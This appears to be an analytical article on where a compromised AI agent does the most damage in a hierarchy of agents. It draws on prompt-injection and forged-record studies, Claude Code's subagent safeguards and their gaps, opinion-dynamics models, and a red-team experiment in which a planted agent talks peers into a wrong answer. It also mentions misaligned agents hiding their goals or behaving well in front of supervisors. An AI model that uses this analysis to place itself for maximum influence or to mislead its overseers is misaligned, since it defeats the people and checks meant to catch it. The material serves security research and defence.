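# Where in a hierarchy of AI agents a compromised agent does the most damage

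## Agent hierarchies, compromised agents and measures of damage

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages. In a hierarchy of AI agents, one agent at the top receives a task, splits it among the agents below and combines their reports into a single result. The agents below may split their parts again. Developers build systems this way because a big task can involve more text than one model can process at once, because the parts can run at the same time, and because a cheaper model can often handle the easier parts.

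The drawback is that no single agent reads everything. Each one relies on text that another agent wrote, so a compromised agent can spoil work it never touched. How much damage it does depends on its place in the hierarchy and on what counts as damage.

In a hierarchy of AI agents, the orchestrator is the top agent, which splits the task and issues the result. A manager is in the middle, with other agents below it, and a worker has none below it. Other systems pass work down a line from stage to stage, or have agents of equal rank debate. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, write that a hierarchy makes it easier to enforce rules centrally and keep privileges separate. They warn that it also concentrates authority, so a compromised orchestrator can misdirect many agents at once.

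### Instructions down, reports up

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of an agent hierarchy in use. In the setup Anthropic documented in November 2026, the user talks to a main agent, which can start "subagents" to do parts of the job. Subagents can start their own subagents. The default limits are three layers below the main agent and 20 subagents running at once.

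Suppose a user asks for a review of a change to some payment software. The main agent, the orchestrator, writes a task message and starts a reviewer. The reviewer has the task message, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files, but not the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already opened. It finds three suspicious passages and starts a verifier for each one, which makes the reviewer a manager and the verifiers workers. Each verifier reads the code, perhaps runs a test, and sends back a summary. The reviewer condenses the three summaries into one report, which the main agent reads before answering the user.

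The verifiers read the reviewer's instructions and the code. The reviewer reads the main agent's instructions, the code and three summaries. The main agent reads the user's request and one report. It could open the code, but it delegated the review to avoid doing that. In practice, communication is often less orderly than this tree. In Claude Code, named agents can message one another, the main agent can wake a finished subagent with a follow-up question, and a subagent called a fork starts with the whole conversation so far.

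A mistake passed down the hierarchy shapes what the lower agents look for. They are badly placed to notice it because delegates generally cannot see the full task, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. When information passes up, compression can remove the signs of an error. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a store of files and ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on questions about them. In Claude Code, the orchestrator reliably spotted the warning signs when it opened a forged file itself. When it could only delegate, a weaker subagent's summary often dropped those signs, leaving the orchestrator with a claim that had nothing visibly wrong with it.

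Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the main agent reads it. It neutralises text that imitates its system messages and uses a header to tell the main agent that instructions in the report do not carry the user's authority. But Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether content is malicious, so it would not catch a false finding written in ordinary prose.

### How an agent becomes compromised

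A compromised agent is one that pushes a wrong answer or does its work wrongly, whether through attack, fault or misalignment. The definition ignores intent because a manager that receives a false report has much the same problem whether the worker below it was hijacked or simply performed badly.

Security researchers have studied hostile text more than any other way of compromising an agent. Agents read web pages, documents, emails and the output of other software, and anyone who can write to those places can try to steer them. Sometimes the text contains instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection, but it does not have to. The models that Wang and Mannby tested resisted explicit instructions throughout but were fooled by forgeries that looked like ordinary records. Hostile text can also have effects after the task that brought it in has ended. Baek and colleagues describe a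 compromised agent writing to the group's shared memory, which then contaminates agents that never read the original source.

A faulty or weak model can do damage without an attacker. Reid and colleagues report that such a model usually does excellent work on one task and poor work on a similar one, changes its answers after trivial rewording, and stops following instructions as a conversation grows long. They add that the next agent typically accepts the bad output and builds on it. Weakness and attack also combine. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, delegating to a subagent as strong as the orchestrator added little or no error, while delegating to a cheaper one added a lot.

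A sound model can competently do the wrong work if its instructions are bad. An orchestrator may split a task so that no agent is assigned an important part, an operator may write an agent's standing instructions carelessly, or an attacker may rewrite them. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, represents a single compromised agent by altering only that agent's standing instructions.

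The remaining cause is misalignment, where the model itself pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, and possibly hides the fact.

These causes affect some positions in the hierarchy more than others. Workers read most of the outside material, so hostile documents will tend to reach them first, while a tampered user request goes to the orchestrator. The position where a compromise would do the most damage may therefore not be the one where it is most likely, so a defender needs to estimate both damage and likelihood.

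### The network picture

Researchers draw the group as a network to compare positions exactly. Each agent is a point, and a link from one agent to another means that the first reads the second. Influence runs in the opposite direction, so if a manager reads a worker, the worker influences the manager. Neighbouring levels of a hierarchy usually have links both ways, one for instructions and one for reports.

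Each agent *i* has an opinion xᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that summarises what the agent would answer and how firmly. 0 stands for the right answer and 1 for the wrong answer that the compromised agent pushes. An agent at 0.3 leans towards the right answer but gives the wrong one some credit. "Opinion" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life.

The influence weight wᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s updated opinion that comes from agent *j*. An agent's weights, including the one on its own previous opinion, sum to one. In the simplest model, every agent updates in rounds by taking a weighted average:

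xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

Suppose a manager updates its opinion by putting weight 0.5 on its own previous opinion, 0.3 on worker A's and 0.2 on worker B's. Everyone starts at 0 except A, which is compromised and starts at 1. After one round the manager is at 0.3. If neither worker has moved, the next round takes the manager to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45. Worker A moves the manager again in the second round by repeating its opinion, without offering a new argument.

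In a group of language models, these weights describe how far an agent's answer moves after it reads another's, and nobody sets them directly. How far it moves depends on more than the wording of what it reads. Wang and Mannby found that an identical false report persuaded models more often when it arrived as a subagent's result than when it came as a message from a peer. The rounds are also an idealisation, and they suit agents that talk back and forth better than a subagent that reads one task message, writes one report and stops.

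This model represents a compromised agent as a "stubborn agent", which speaks to others but puts weight 1 on itself, so its opinion stays at 1 throughout the discussion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stubborn agent to represent one that an attacker has prompted to insist on incorrect reasoning. It seems a good fit for that case, because evidence from the group would not change such an agent's position. It also works reasonably well for a faulty model that misreads the same file in the same way every time. The assumption keeps the mathematics simple enough to solve exactly, and one result is that a single stubborn agent can bring a whole group to its opinion if the other agents only average opinions.

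Modeling a compromised agent as one constant number overstates the danger from the many faulty agents that can be corrected. A worker that misread a document, for example, may well back down when a colleague quotes the relevant line. The model also understates the danger from a clever adversary. Baek and colleagues note that a compromised agent may tell different peers different things, behave well in front of its supervisor or coordinate with accomplices. A constant number can't represent any of these behaviors. It also can't represent the agent that Kavathekar and colleagues call Byzantine, which produces contradictory or nonsensical material to derail the work without arguing for any particular answer.

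### Four measures of damage

"The most damaging position" has no single meaning until someone picks a measure. Four are in use or close to it.

The most direct measure of damage is error in the final output, which is how far the orchestrator's result is from the right answer or, over many trials, how often it is wrong or harmful. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) uses this measure, moving a compromised agent from role to role and counting how often the whole system produces harmful answers. This measure matters most to a user who sees only the result.

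The average shift across the honest agents is the mean change in their opinions that the compromised agent causes. Abedini and colleagues use a similar measure, the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion. Their average includes the attacker's own opinion, which makes the attack look stronger in small groups. Even if every other agent ignores the attacker, its share in a group of N agents is 1/N, or 20% in a group of five. A share of r corresponds to an average shift of (N·r − 1)/(N − 1) among the honest agents alone, so a reported share of 50% in a group of five becomes 37.5%.

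The number of agents reached is the number of honest agents whose opinion passes some threshold, such as the point of adopting a false claim. Ranking attacks by this number can give a different order from ranking them by average shift. If an attack moves six honest agents from 0 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the average shift is 0.4 and the number reached is zero. An attack that completely converts two of the six and leaves the rest unchanged has a lower average shift, 0.33, but reaches two agents. The number reached matters most where agents keep memories or go on to other tasks, since a converted agent can carry the error with it.

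Speed is the number of rounds or messages before the damage reaches a given level. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks the fraction of agents that have adopted a planted error at each message step, so the same curve shows both reach and speed. In chains of agents, the fraction climbed one step at a time. In star-shaped networks, where one agent (the hub) is linked to all the others and the others (the leaves) are linked only to the hub, the fraction jumped once the hub adopted the error. Positions with the same long-run effect can differ in speed. In the averaging model of Abedini and colleagues, a fixed-opinion leaf wins over the same agents as a fixed-opinion hub, but takes longer. A group that stops after three rounds may therefore stop before the leaf has had its full effect.

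The position that ranks as most damaging can change with the measure of damage. Suppose a hierarchy has seven agents: an orchestrator, two managers and four workers. In one case, a compromised orchestrator splits the task properly and collects six honest reports, then writes a false answer. The error in the final output is total, but the average shift and the number of honest agents reached are both zero. In another case, a compromised worker sends a false claim to the other three workers and both managers, and all five adopt it. The orchestrator tests the claim, finds that it fails and discards it. The attack has reached five of the six honest agents, with an average shift of about 0.83, but the final output is correct. Experiments disagree about which position is worst, and part of the reason may be that they used different measures.

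### Authority to act

All four measures track what agents say and conclude. An agent with permission to delete files, move money or publish code can do serious harm without persuading anyone. A worker could wipe a database and report truthfully on everything else, and no other agent's opinion would change. Baek and colleagues treat the integrity of actions and authorisations as a separate security property, and observe that individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody authorised.

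Claude Code keeps authority separate from messages between agents. According to Anthropic, an operator can restrict which tools a subagent has, no message from any agent counts as the user's approval, and no agent can change another's permission settings by writing to it. If a false report leads the main agent to attempt an action, that action must still pass the session's permission checks. The separation is incomplete, because a subagent inherits the main conversation's permission mode by default. Also, when a background subagent asks the user for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to the whole session, so a subagent's request can expand what the main agent is allowed to do.

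An agent's rank in the hierarchy need not match its power to act. Claude Code's built-in search agent can read files but not edit them, whereas a worker in another hierarchy might have the credentials to change a live system. Influence weights would give two such workers the same score if the same agents read their output equally closely.

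## One fixed-opinion agent among agents that only average

The weighted-average rule for updating opinions is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974 as a model of how groups reach agreement. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* that when every agent follows the rule, the opinions in a connected group converge on a weighted average of their starting values. If the group is large and no agent is too central, the starting errors mostly cancel out. They also prove that a single fixed-opinion agent always brings the rest of a connected finite group to its own opinion, regardless of its position.

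### Four rounds on a chain

In an example chain of three agents, the manager gives half its weight to the worker's opinion and half to the orchestrator's. The orchestrator gives half to the manager's opinion and half to its own previous one. The compromised worker stays at 1, the wrong answer, while the other two start at 0.

| Round | Worker (fixed) | Manager | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
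| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.5 |

In round 1 the manager's opinion moves to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The orchestrator's opinion doesn't change because it has only read the manager's old opinion. In round 2 the error reaches the orchestrator too, and after that the manager receives it from both sides. By round 20 the orchestrator's opinion is 0.98.

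The opinions can only settle at 1. Once they stop changing, the lowest opinion held by an honest agent is still an average of the opinions that agent reads. None of those is lower, so they must all equal it. The same holds for the agents that those agents read, and so on along the links until one of them reads the fixed-opinion agent, which is at 1. The lowest opinion is therefore 1. The opinions do settle, because in this chain the largest remaining gap shrinks by at least a quarter every two rounds. A bigger network may close a much smaller fraction over many more rounds, but the fraction is never zero.

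Nothing in this argument depends on where the fixed-opinion agent sits. It only requires that every honest agent reads it, directly or through others, and that no other agent has a fixed opinion. Size is no protection either. Amir and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid with one fixed-opinion agent among them, and its influence spread without limit. (When they rounded every opinion to the nearest hundredth, its influence stayed within a certain distance.)

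Even an agent that listens to the others can mislead the group. Amir and colleagues prove that one agent that follows the averaging rule, but misreads its neighbours by a tiny amount each round, can move the group to any opinion. Averaging doesn't pull opinions back towards the facts, so small errors can add up.

If no agent's opinion is fixed and each agent weights its neighbours equally, an agent's starting opinion counts in proportion to its number of links, according to *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012). In a star with one hub and nine leaves, the hub's starting opinion makes up half of the final agreement and each leaf's makes up one eighteenth. A hub that starts out wrong but still averages its neighbours' opinions therefore does nine times as much damage as a leaf that does the same. If either the hub or a leaf never changes its opinion, all the other agents end up adopting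 that opinion.

### Tracing an opinion back to its source

The takeover is easier to understand by tracing opinions back to their source. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) do this in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, for a version of the model in which an agent copies outright the opinion of whichever neighbour it meets. The trail leads from an agent to the one it last copied, then to the one that agent had last copied before that, and so on. This trail is a random walk through the network, and it can stop for good only at an agent that copies nobody.

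The same reading works for averaging, with the influence weights as the probabilities of each step: from agent *i*, the walk goes to agent *j* with probability wᵢⱼ. If all the honest agents start at 0 and the compromised one is at 1, then

xᵢ(t) = the chance that a walk from *i* reaches the fixed-opinion agent within *t* steps.

In the chain, a walk from the orchestrator reaches the worker in two steps only if it goes to the manager (probability 0.5) and then to the worker (0.5 again). The probability of both steps is 0.25, which equals the orchestrator's opinion in round 2. A walk may take a long time to reach the fixed-opinion agent, but on a finite network where every agent has a route to it, the walk gets there with probability 1.

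The length of the walk depends on the compromised agent's position. Starting from the orchestrator, the walk takes six steps on average to reach a compromised worker, but only two if the manager is the compromised agent.

In a star the difference is much larger. Suppose each honest agent in the ten-agent star keeps half its weight on its own previous opinion and divides the rest equally among the agents it reads. A compromised hub brings every leaf to 0.94 after four rounds. In the same time, a compromised leaf brings the hub to only 0.14 and the other leaves to 0.08, because the hub gives each leaf one eighteenth of its weight. The hub doesn't pass 0.5 until round 23. The walk from an honest leaf takes 2 steps on average to reach a compromised hub and 36 to reach a compromised leaf.

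If the hub is an orchestrator that issues its result after four rounds, a compromised leaf has barely moved that result, so the theorem about the end point is a poor guide to the risk. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* relates how fast a fixed opinion spreads to the distance between honest and fixed-opinion agents, the bottlenecks between them, and the number of links the honest agents have. It concludes, on heuristic grounds, that opinions generally spread well from highly connected agents.

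### Two fixed opinions in competition

If a second fixed-opinion agent holds the right answer, 0, the walk can stop at either fixed-opinion agent. Each honest agent's long-run average opinion is then the chance that its walk reaches the wrong agent before the right one. The honest agents' starting opinions don't affect this average. Location now affects where average opinions end up as well as how fast they get there. Acemoglu and colleagues work out several cases in which agents weight their neighbours equally.

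On a line with the two fixed-opinion agents at the ends, average opinions rise in equal steps from one end to the other. Three honest agents in between have averages of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent on a side branch has the same average as the agent where its branch joins the line.

In a star, the outcome depends on which agent is at the hub. If that agent is fixed at 0, every honest leaf ends at 0 and a compromised leaf has no effect, since no walk can reach it without passing through the hub. If the compromised agent is at the hub, every honest leaf ends at 1. If both fixed-opinion agents are leaves, every honest agent averages 0.5.

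Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two tight clusters of six agents joined by a single link, with one fixed-opinion agent in each. Each cluster mostly follows its own fixed-opinion member. The opinions of the two honest agents at the ends of the link average 0.2 and 0.8, and those of the other honest agents average 0.1 or 0.9, depending on their cluster.

These differences between honest agents largely disappear in large networks where information mixes quickly and few links lead to the fixed-opinion agents. The walk usually takes so long to reach either of them that its starting point has little effect on which one it reaches first. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that most honest agents in such a network have nearly the same long-run average opinion.

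If all agents update together by the averaging rule, their opinions settle at the values above. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, agents instead meet one at a time in random order, and an honest agent moves part of the way towards whichever agent it has just met. They prove that if an honest agent is within reach of two opposed fixed opinions, its opinion never settles, although its average opinion over time converges. It also never reaches lasting agreement with any other agent. Yildiz and co-authors (2013) studied opposed fixed-opinion agents in the copying version, where, according to Amir and colleagues, the group also no longer reaches consensus.

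The size of the swings depends on how far the agent moves at each meeting. An honest agent that is equally likely to meet the agent at 0 or the one at 1 has a long-run average opinion of 0.5, however far it moves. If it moves a tenth of the way toward the other agent's opinion each time, its own opinion has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If it moves halfway, its opinion is eventually equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it copies the other agent outright, its opinion is always 0 or 1. A user who asks the copying agent for an answer at one particular moment gets a completely wrong one half the time, so the order in which an orchestrator reads its reports could matter a good deal.

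### The best position against an opponent

An attacker who can compromise one agent, and who knows which agents will hold firm for the right answer, wants to find the position that most raises the average opinion. In *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013) solve part of this problem for trees (networks without loops) whose links all have equal strength.

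The compromised agent's best position against a single opponent at the edge of the tree is right next to it, where it cuts the opponent off and every other agent's opinion ends at 1. If there are two or more opponents at the edges, the best position is on a path between two of them. If any agent on such a path has three or more links, the best position is one of those branching points.

The most damaging position need not be the exact middle. Suppose five agents form a line, with the two ends fixed at 0 and A, B and C between them, and three more agents read only A. Compromising B, in the centre, gives the other honest agents an average opinion of 0.5. Compromising A gives them 0.8, because the three attached agents have no other source. Compromising one of those three gives only 0.34. So when opponents are present, a position is valuable to an attacker because it lies between honest agents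 and the people or programs that would correct them.

*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* proves that each agent an attacker adds raises the average opinion by less than it would have if placed earlier. Picking positions one at a time therefore works well.

### Agents that sometimes listen

All of these results assume an agent whose opinion never changes. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) relaxes that assumption. In its model, agents meet in pairs, and two ordinary agents both adopt the average of their opinions. Some agents are "forceful", meaning that in some meetings they pull the other agent's opinion towards their own without changing theirs. But every forceful agent is sometimes influenced by another agent.

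That small concession changes the result. The whole group still reaches agreement, but on a mixture of everyone's starting opinions, where a fixed-opinion agent would have left only its own. The paper takes the truth to be the plain average of the starting opinions, so with *n* agents each one's proper share in the final mixture is 1/n. The authors then limit how far the expected shares can stray from that:

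distance from equal shares ≤ (F / n) / (1 − λ₂)

Here F adds up, over all pairs, the chance that one agent meets the other and moves toward its opinion without influencing it in return. The spectral gap, 1 − λ₂, measures how quickly information mixes through the network, and is larger when there are many routes between agents. In networks that stay well connected as they grow, the harm from a fixed number of forceful agents, each with a fixed amount of influence, shrinks toward zero because the rest of the group moderates the forceful agents' opinions before they can spread. The harm can remain large in a network of loosely joined clusters, where a forceful agent may listen only to agents it has already persuaded.

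Position matters for a forceful agent even without an opponent. Acemoglu and colleagues model six agents, one of them forceful, in two clusters of three joined by one link. If the forceful agent uses its force on the agent across the link, its whole cluster gains, and that cluster's starting opinions make up 62.5% of the final agreement instead of 50%. If it uses the same force on a member of its own cluster, its own share rises from 16.7% to about 19.7%, that member's share falls by the same amount, and the other four agents' shares don't change.

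Limited harm can still be large. Suppose a manager puts weight 0.3 on a worker, the worker puts 0.01 on the manager, and each puts the rest on itself. They will eventually agree on an opinion 97% of the way from the manager's starting opinion to the worker's (0.3 / 0.31). In a group this small, a member that puts very little weight on others is almost as dangerous as one with a fixed opinion.

The honest agents in these models are also unusually easy to persuade, because they give no lasting weight to their own first judgement. Language models seem to behave differently. Abedini et al. cite a finding by Yazici et al. (2026) that DeGroot's rule describes groups of language-model agents poorly. A model in which each agent keeps giving some weight to its initial view fit Abedini et al.'s own experiments much better.

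## Centre or edge: how position matters when agents keep part of their own judgement

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds anchoring to DeGroot's averaging rule. In every round, each agent moves part of the way back to its initial opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people influence one another's opinions, and Abedini and colleagues apply it to groups of language-model agents. With anchoring, a lone compromised agent's influence depends on its position, whereas under DeGroot's rule it wins over the whole group from any position.

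### The rule, term by term

In each round, agent *i* forms its new opinion like this:

xᵢ(t+1) = γ sᵢ + (1 − γ) α xᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

In the anchoring term, γ sᵢ, sᵢ is the agent's first judgement, made before it read any other agent, and γ is the share of every new opinion that comes directly from that judgement. The middle term is inertia, where a share α of the remainder comes from the agent's opinion in the previous round. The last term is the neighbours' part. The influence weights wᵢⱼ divide up only this part, so they now sum to one over the neighbours alone.

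If γ is 0.25 and α is 0.5, each new opinion is 25% the agent's first judgement, 37.5% its previous opinion and 37.5% its neighbours' opinions. If the agent's first judgement was 0 and its only neighbour is fixed at 1, its opinion moves to 0.375, then 0.52, 0.57 and 0.59, and settles at 0.6. Under plain averaging, it would approach 1.

That 0.6 is the agent's peer pull, ψ. Once an opinion has settled, the previous opinion and the new one are equal, so what matters is the size of the neighbours' part compared with the anchor:

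ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)]

settled opinion = (1 − ψ) × first judgement + ψ × weighted average of neighbours' opinions

In the example, ψ = 0.375 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.6. Without an anchor, ψ is 1 however slowly the agent moves, and a single fixed-opinion agent takes over as before. But inertia gives even a weak anchor more influence. When γ is 0.05, ψ is 0.95 without inertia and drops to about 0.66 when α is 0.9, because the neighbours' part of each update is then small too.

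In the random-walk picture, an anchor acts like a private fixed-opinion agent beside each honest agent, giving the walk an extra place to stop. At each honest agent, the walk ends at that agent's own first judgement with probability 1 − ψ and moves on to a neighbour with probability ψ. The walk therefore has several chances to stop before it reaches a distant compromised agent, so distance permanently reduces the damage, whereas in the averaging model it only delayed it.

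### A compromised hub

Suppose every honest agent has a first judgement of 0 and the same ψ, and the compromised agent stays at 1. If the compromised agent is the hub of a star, each honest leaf reads nothing else. Its settled opinion is (1 − ψ) × 0 + ψ × 1, which is simply ψ. With the attacker's own opinion counted, as Abedini and colleagues count it, its share of the average in a group of N agents is:

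hub share = 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

The influence weight w does not appear in this formula. It describes how an agent divides its attention among the agents it reads, and a leaf reads only one, so the hub gets all of it. A leaf has no other colleague to trust more. It can resist only by relying more on its own judgement, which means a lower ψ. (The paper's proposed defence, which lowers w for agents with poor records, therefore has nothing to work on in the model when the hub is compromised.)

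### Fully connected groups and compromised leaves

If every agent reads every other, the honest agents all settle on the same opinion, x. Each gives a share w of its attention to the compromised agent and 1 − w to agents at x, so x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x]. Solving gives x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)].

A compromised leaf has to work through the hub. The hub settles at h = ψ[w + (1 − w)l], where l is the opinion of the honest leaves, and each of those leaves settles at l = ψh. Together these give h = ψw / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)]. The square appears because an opinion that travels from the hub to a leaf and back meets two anchors. Averaging over the whole group produces the paper's formulas:

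fully connected share = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)])

leaf share = 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)])

With six agents, ψ at 0.6 and w at 0.2 (equal attention to five neighbours), the results are:

| Compromised agent's position | Share of the group average | Average opinion of honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Fully connected group | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Leaf | 0.26 | 0.11 |

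Nearly two thirds of the leaf's share is its own unchanged opinion. If we count only the effect on honest agents, the hub does more than five times as much damage as the leaf.

Abedini and colleagues state that this order holds for any group of three or more, for any ψ and w between 0 and 1. The proof in their appendix uses only N and α, so it doesn't cover every case, but the general result follows from the formulas. A fully connected attacker's effect on honest agents is ψ multiplied by w / [1 − ψ(1 − w)], which is always below 1. The leaf formula has ψ² instead of ψ in that denominator, which makes the effect smaller still, and most of the honest agents are one step further from a leaf attacker.

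The comparison assumes the same w in each position. An unusually persuasive compromised leaf that gets 0.8 of the hub's attention raises the honest average to 0.35, which is higher than an ordinary compromised member of a fully connected group raises it. But even with all of the hub's attention, a leaf raises the average only to 0.41, compared with 0.60 for a compromised hub.

The group average also understates how much more damage a compromised hub does than a compromised leaf if the hub is an orchestrator that issues the result. A compromised hub then issues its own opinion of 1, whereas in the example a compromised leaf moves the hub's opinion to only 0.17.

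All of this depends heavily on ψ. The next table keeps six agents and w at 0.2, and shows the average opinion of the honest agents:

| Peer pull ψ | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

When honest agents hold firmly to their own judgement, a compromised hub does about ten times as much damage as a leaf, though neither does much. If they barely do so, the model approaches plain averaging and an attacker is effective from any position. An agent's position at the edge is therefore reassuring only if the agents around it hold firmly to their own judgement.

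### Takeover conditions and large groups

Abedini and colleagues call the group hijacked when the attacker's share of the average passes one half. The conditions are:

- hub: ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)]
- fully connected: w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ)
- leaf: w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + ψ²(N − 2)]

In a group of six, a hub needs only a ψ above 0.4. If ψ is 0.6, a member of a fully connected group needs an attention weight w above 0.44, more than twice an equal share, and a leaf needs a w above 0.97. With a seventh agent, the leaf's threshold rises above 1, so no amount of attention is enough.

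These thresholds overstate the danger a little, because they count the attacker's own opinion. In a group of six, a share of one half means the honest agents average 0.4, so they still lean towards the right answer. An attacker at the hub can push the honest average past one half only if ψ is above 0.5. With ψ at 0.6, an attacker in a fully connected group can do so only if w is above 0.67, and an attacker at a leaf can't do it at all.

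As the group grows, a compromised hub's share approaches ψ. If honest agents give all their neighbours equal attention, w shrinks as neighbours are added, so the shares of a compromised leaf and of an attacker in a fully connected group fall to zero. If the attacker keeps w fixed, its share approaches ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)] in a fully connected group and ψ²w / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)] for a leaf. With ψ at 0.6 and w at 0.2, those limits are 0.23 and 0.10.

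Adding agents spreads the damage more thinly, so the share falls towards zero, but the total damage does not. With equal attention and ψ at 0.6, the total shift across all the honest agents in a fully connected group approaches 1.5, as if the attacker had completely converted one and a half agents. For an attacker at a leaf, the total approaches 0.56.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that adding honest agents makes every arrangement safer. For a compromised hub, the formula supports this only because the attacker's own opinion makes up less of the average as the group grows. The honest leaves settle at ψ regardless of the group's size.

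### The position experiment

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran discussions among 4, 6 or 8 agents, one of them compromised. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and two multiple-choice tasks with 100 questions each. One task tests common sense, and the other involves choosing a software tool to suit a request. Each agent answered alone first, then read its neighbours' answers and revised its own over ten rounds. In every round it also stated a probability for each of the five options. The researchers instructed the compromised agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view.

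The attack success rate in this study is the proportion of honest agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly by the end of a run without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. These figures are averages over models, tasks and four sets of personality instructions for the honest agents.

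These figures are close to the worked example's shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26 only by coincidence. The example's ψ of 0.6 was chosen for illustration, not estimated from the data. Its shares include the attacker, which the success rates leave out, and they measure how far opinions move on average, whereas a success rate counts answers that flip. The experiment can test only the order of the positions.

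The hub attack had the highest success rate in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, task and personality instructions in the paper's detailed results. The order of the other two attacks is less consistent. A leaf attack did better than an attack in a fully connected group in 8 combinations and tied in 3, although it never led by more than six percentage points.

One result goes against the model. Making honest agents more agreeable should raise ψ, which in the model can only increase the attacker's share. With compromised hubs, the attacker's success rate did rise on average, from 0.51 against moderately agreeable agents to about 0.80 against highly agreeable ones. But with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, highly agreeable agents were harder to mislead in all 16 comparisons where the attacker was at a leaf or in a fully connected group. This is probably because the instructions told highly agreeable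 agents to shift further when several peers agreed. Every honest agent in a fully connected group hears from several honest peers, as does the hub when a leaf is compromised, but a leaf under a compromised hub hears from none.

Going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attacker's success rate, most of all where the attacker was already in a weak position. It also lowered the rate somewhat when the hub was compromised. This differs slightly from the model, in which the honest leaves' opinions don't depend on the size of the group.

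In one example from the paper, six Gemini 3 Flash agents in a star had to choose a tool for sending a text message. The right answer was SMS_v2, but the compromised leaf argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real messaging tool was petFood. All five honest agents started with the right answer. The hub switched after one round and the other leaves after two. At round ten, the whole group still agreed on petFood, giving it a probability of about 98% or 99%. Agents with a ψ of 0.6 could not have reached probabilities that high. On this question, the honest agents' first judgements had almost no lasting influence.

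### How much the fit proves

Abedini and colleagues also fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to the probabilities the agents stated. They measured the fit with R², the fraction of the variation in those probabilities that the fitted curves account for. Across models and tasks, R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 when they fitted all the rounds, and from 0.77 to 0.97 when they fitted rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B followed the rule closely, and the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, followed it least closely.

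That is a good fit, but the test was fairly easy. Opinions in these discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so by round 7 there is often little left to predict. A forecast that every agent keeps its round-7 opinion might have done nearly as well, and the paper doesn't compare the model with that forecast or with plain averaging. It also doesn't report how many parameters each fit used, which matters because a flexible rule can follow a short, smooth curve without describing what produced it.

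The instructions may also have helped. The prompt for highly agreeable agents told them to shift their beliefs by 70–80% when a peer gave any reasoning at all. The prompt for moderately agreeable agents told them to shift by 30–40% when a peer exposed a real gap in their reasoning, and by 5–10% at most otherwise. Agents that follow such instructions will move part of the way towards their neighbours each round, which is close to the model's assumption. The agents also reported their probabilities on request, in response to a prompt that repeated their previous figures. These reported probabilities may not match how the same agents would behave when writing code or summarising documents.

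This weakens the case for using the formulas to calculate the damage to a particular system, but it doesn't undermine the position experiment, whose results are counts of answers and don't depend on fitted curves.

### What pulls agents back

Plain averaging, or DeGroot's rule, does worse. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss debatable topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks. The rule predicted the final position (for, neutral or against) correctly 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But it predicted speed well, as the number of rounds it took for disagreement to halve closely matched the theoretical value calculated from the network's links and weights.

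These results don't support personal anchors either. The agents ended close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas agents that each held on to a different first judgement would have stayed apart. Where they ended depended mainly on the topic. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, and even groups that started in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the drift was towards being in favour.

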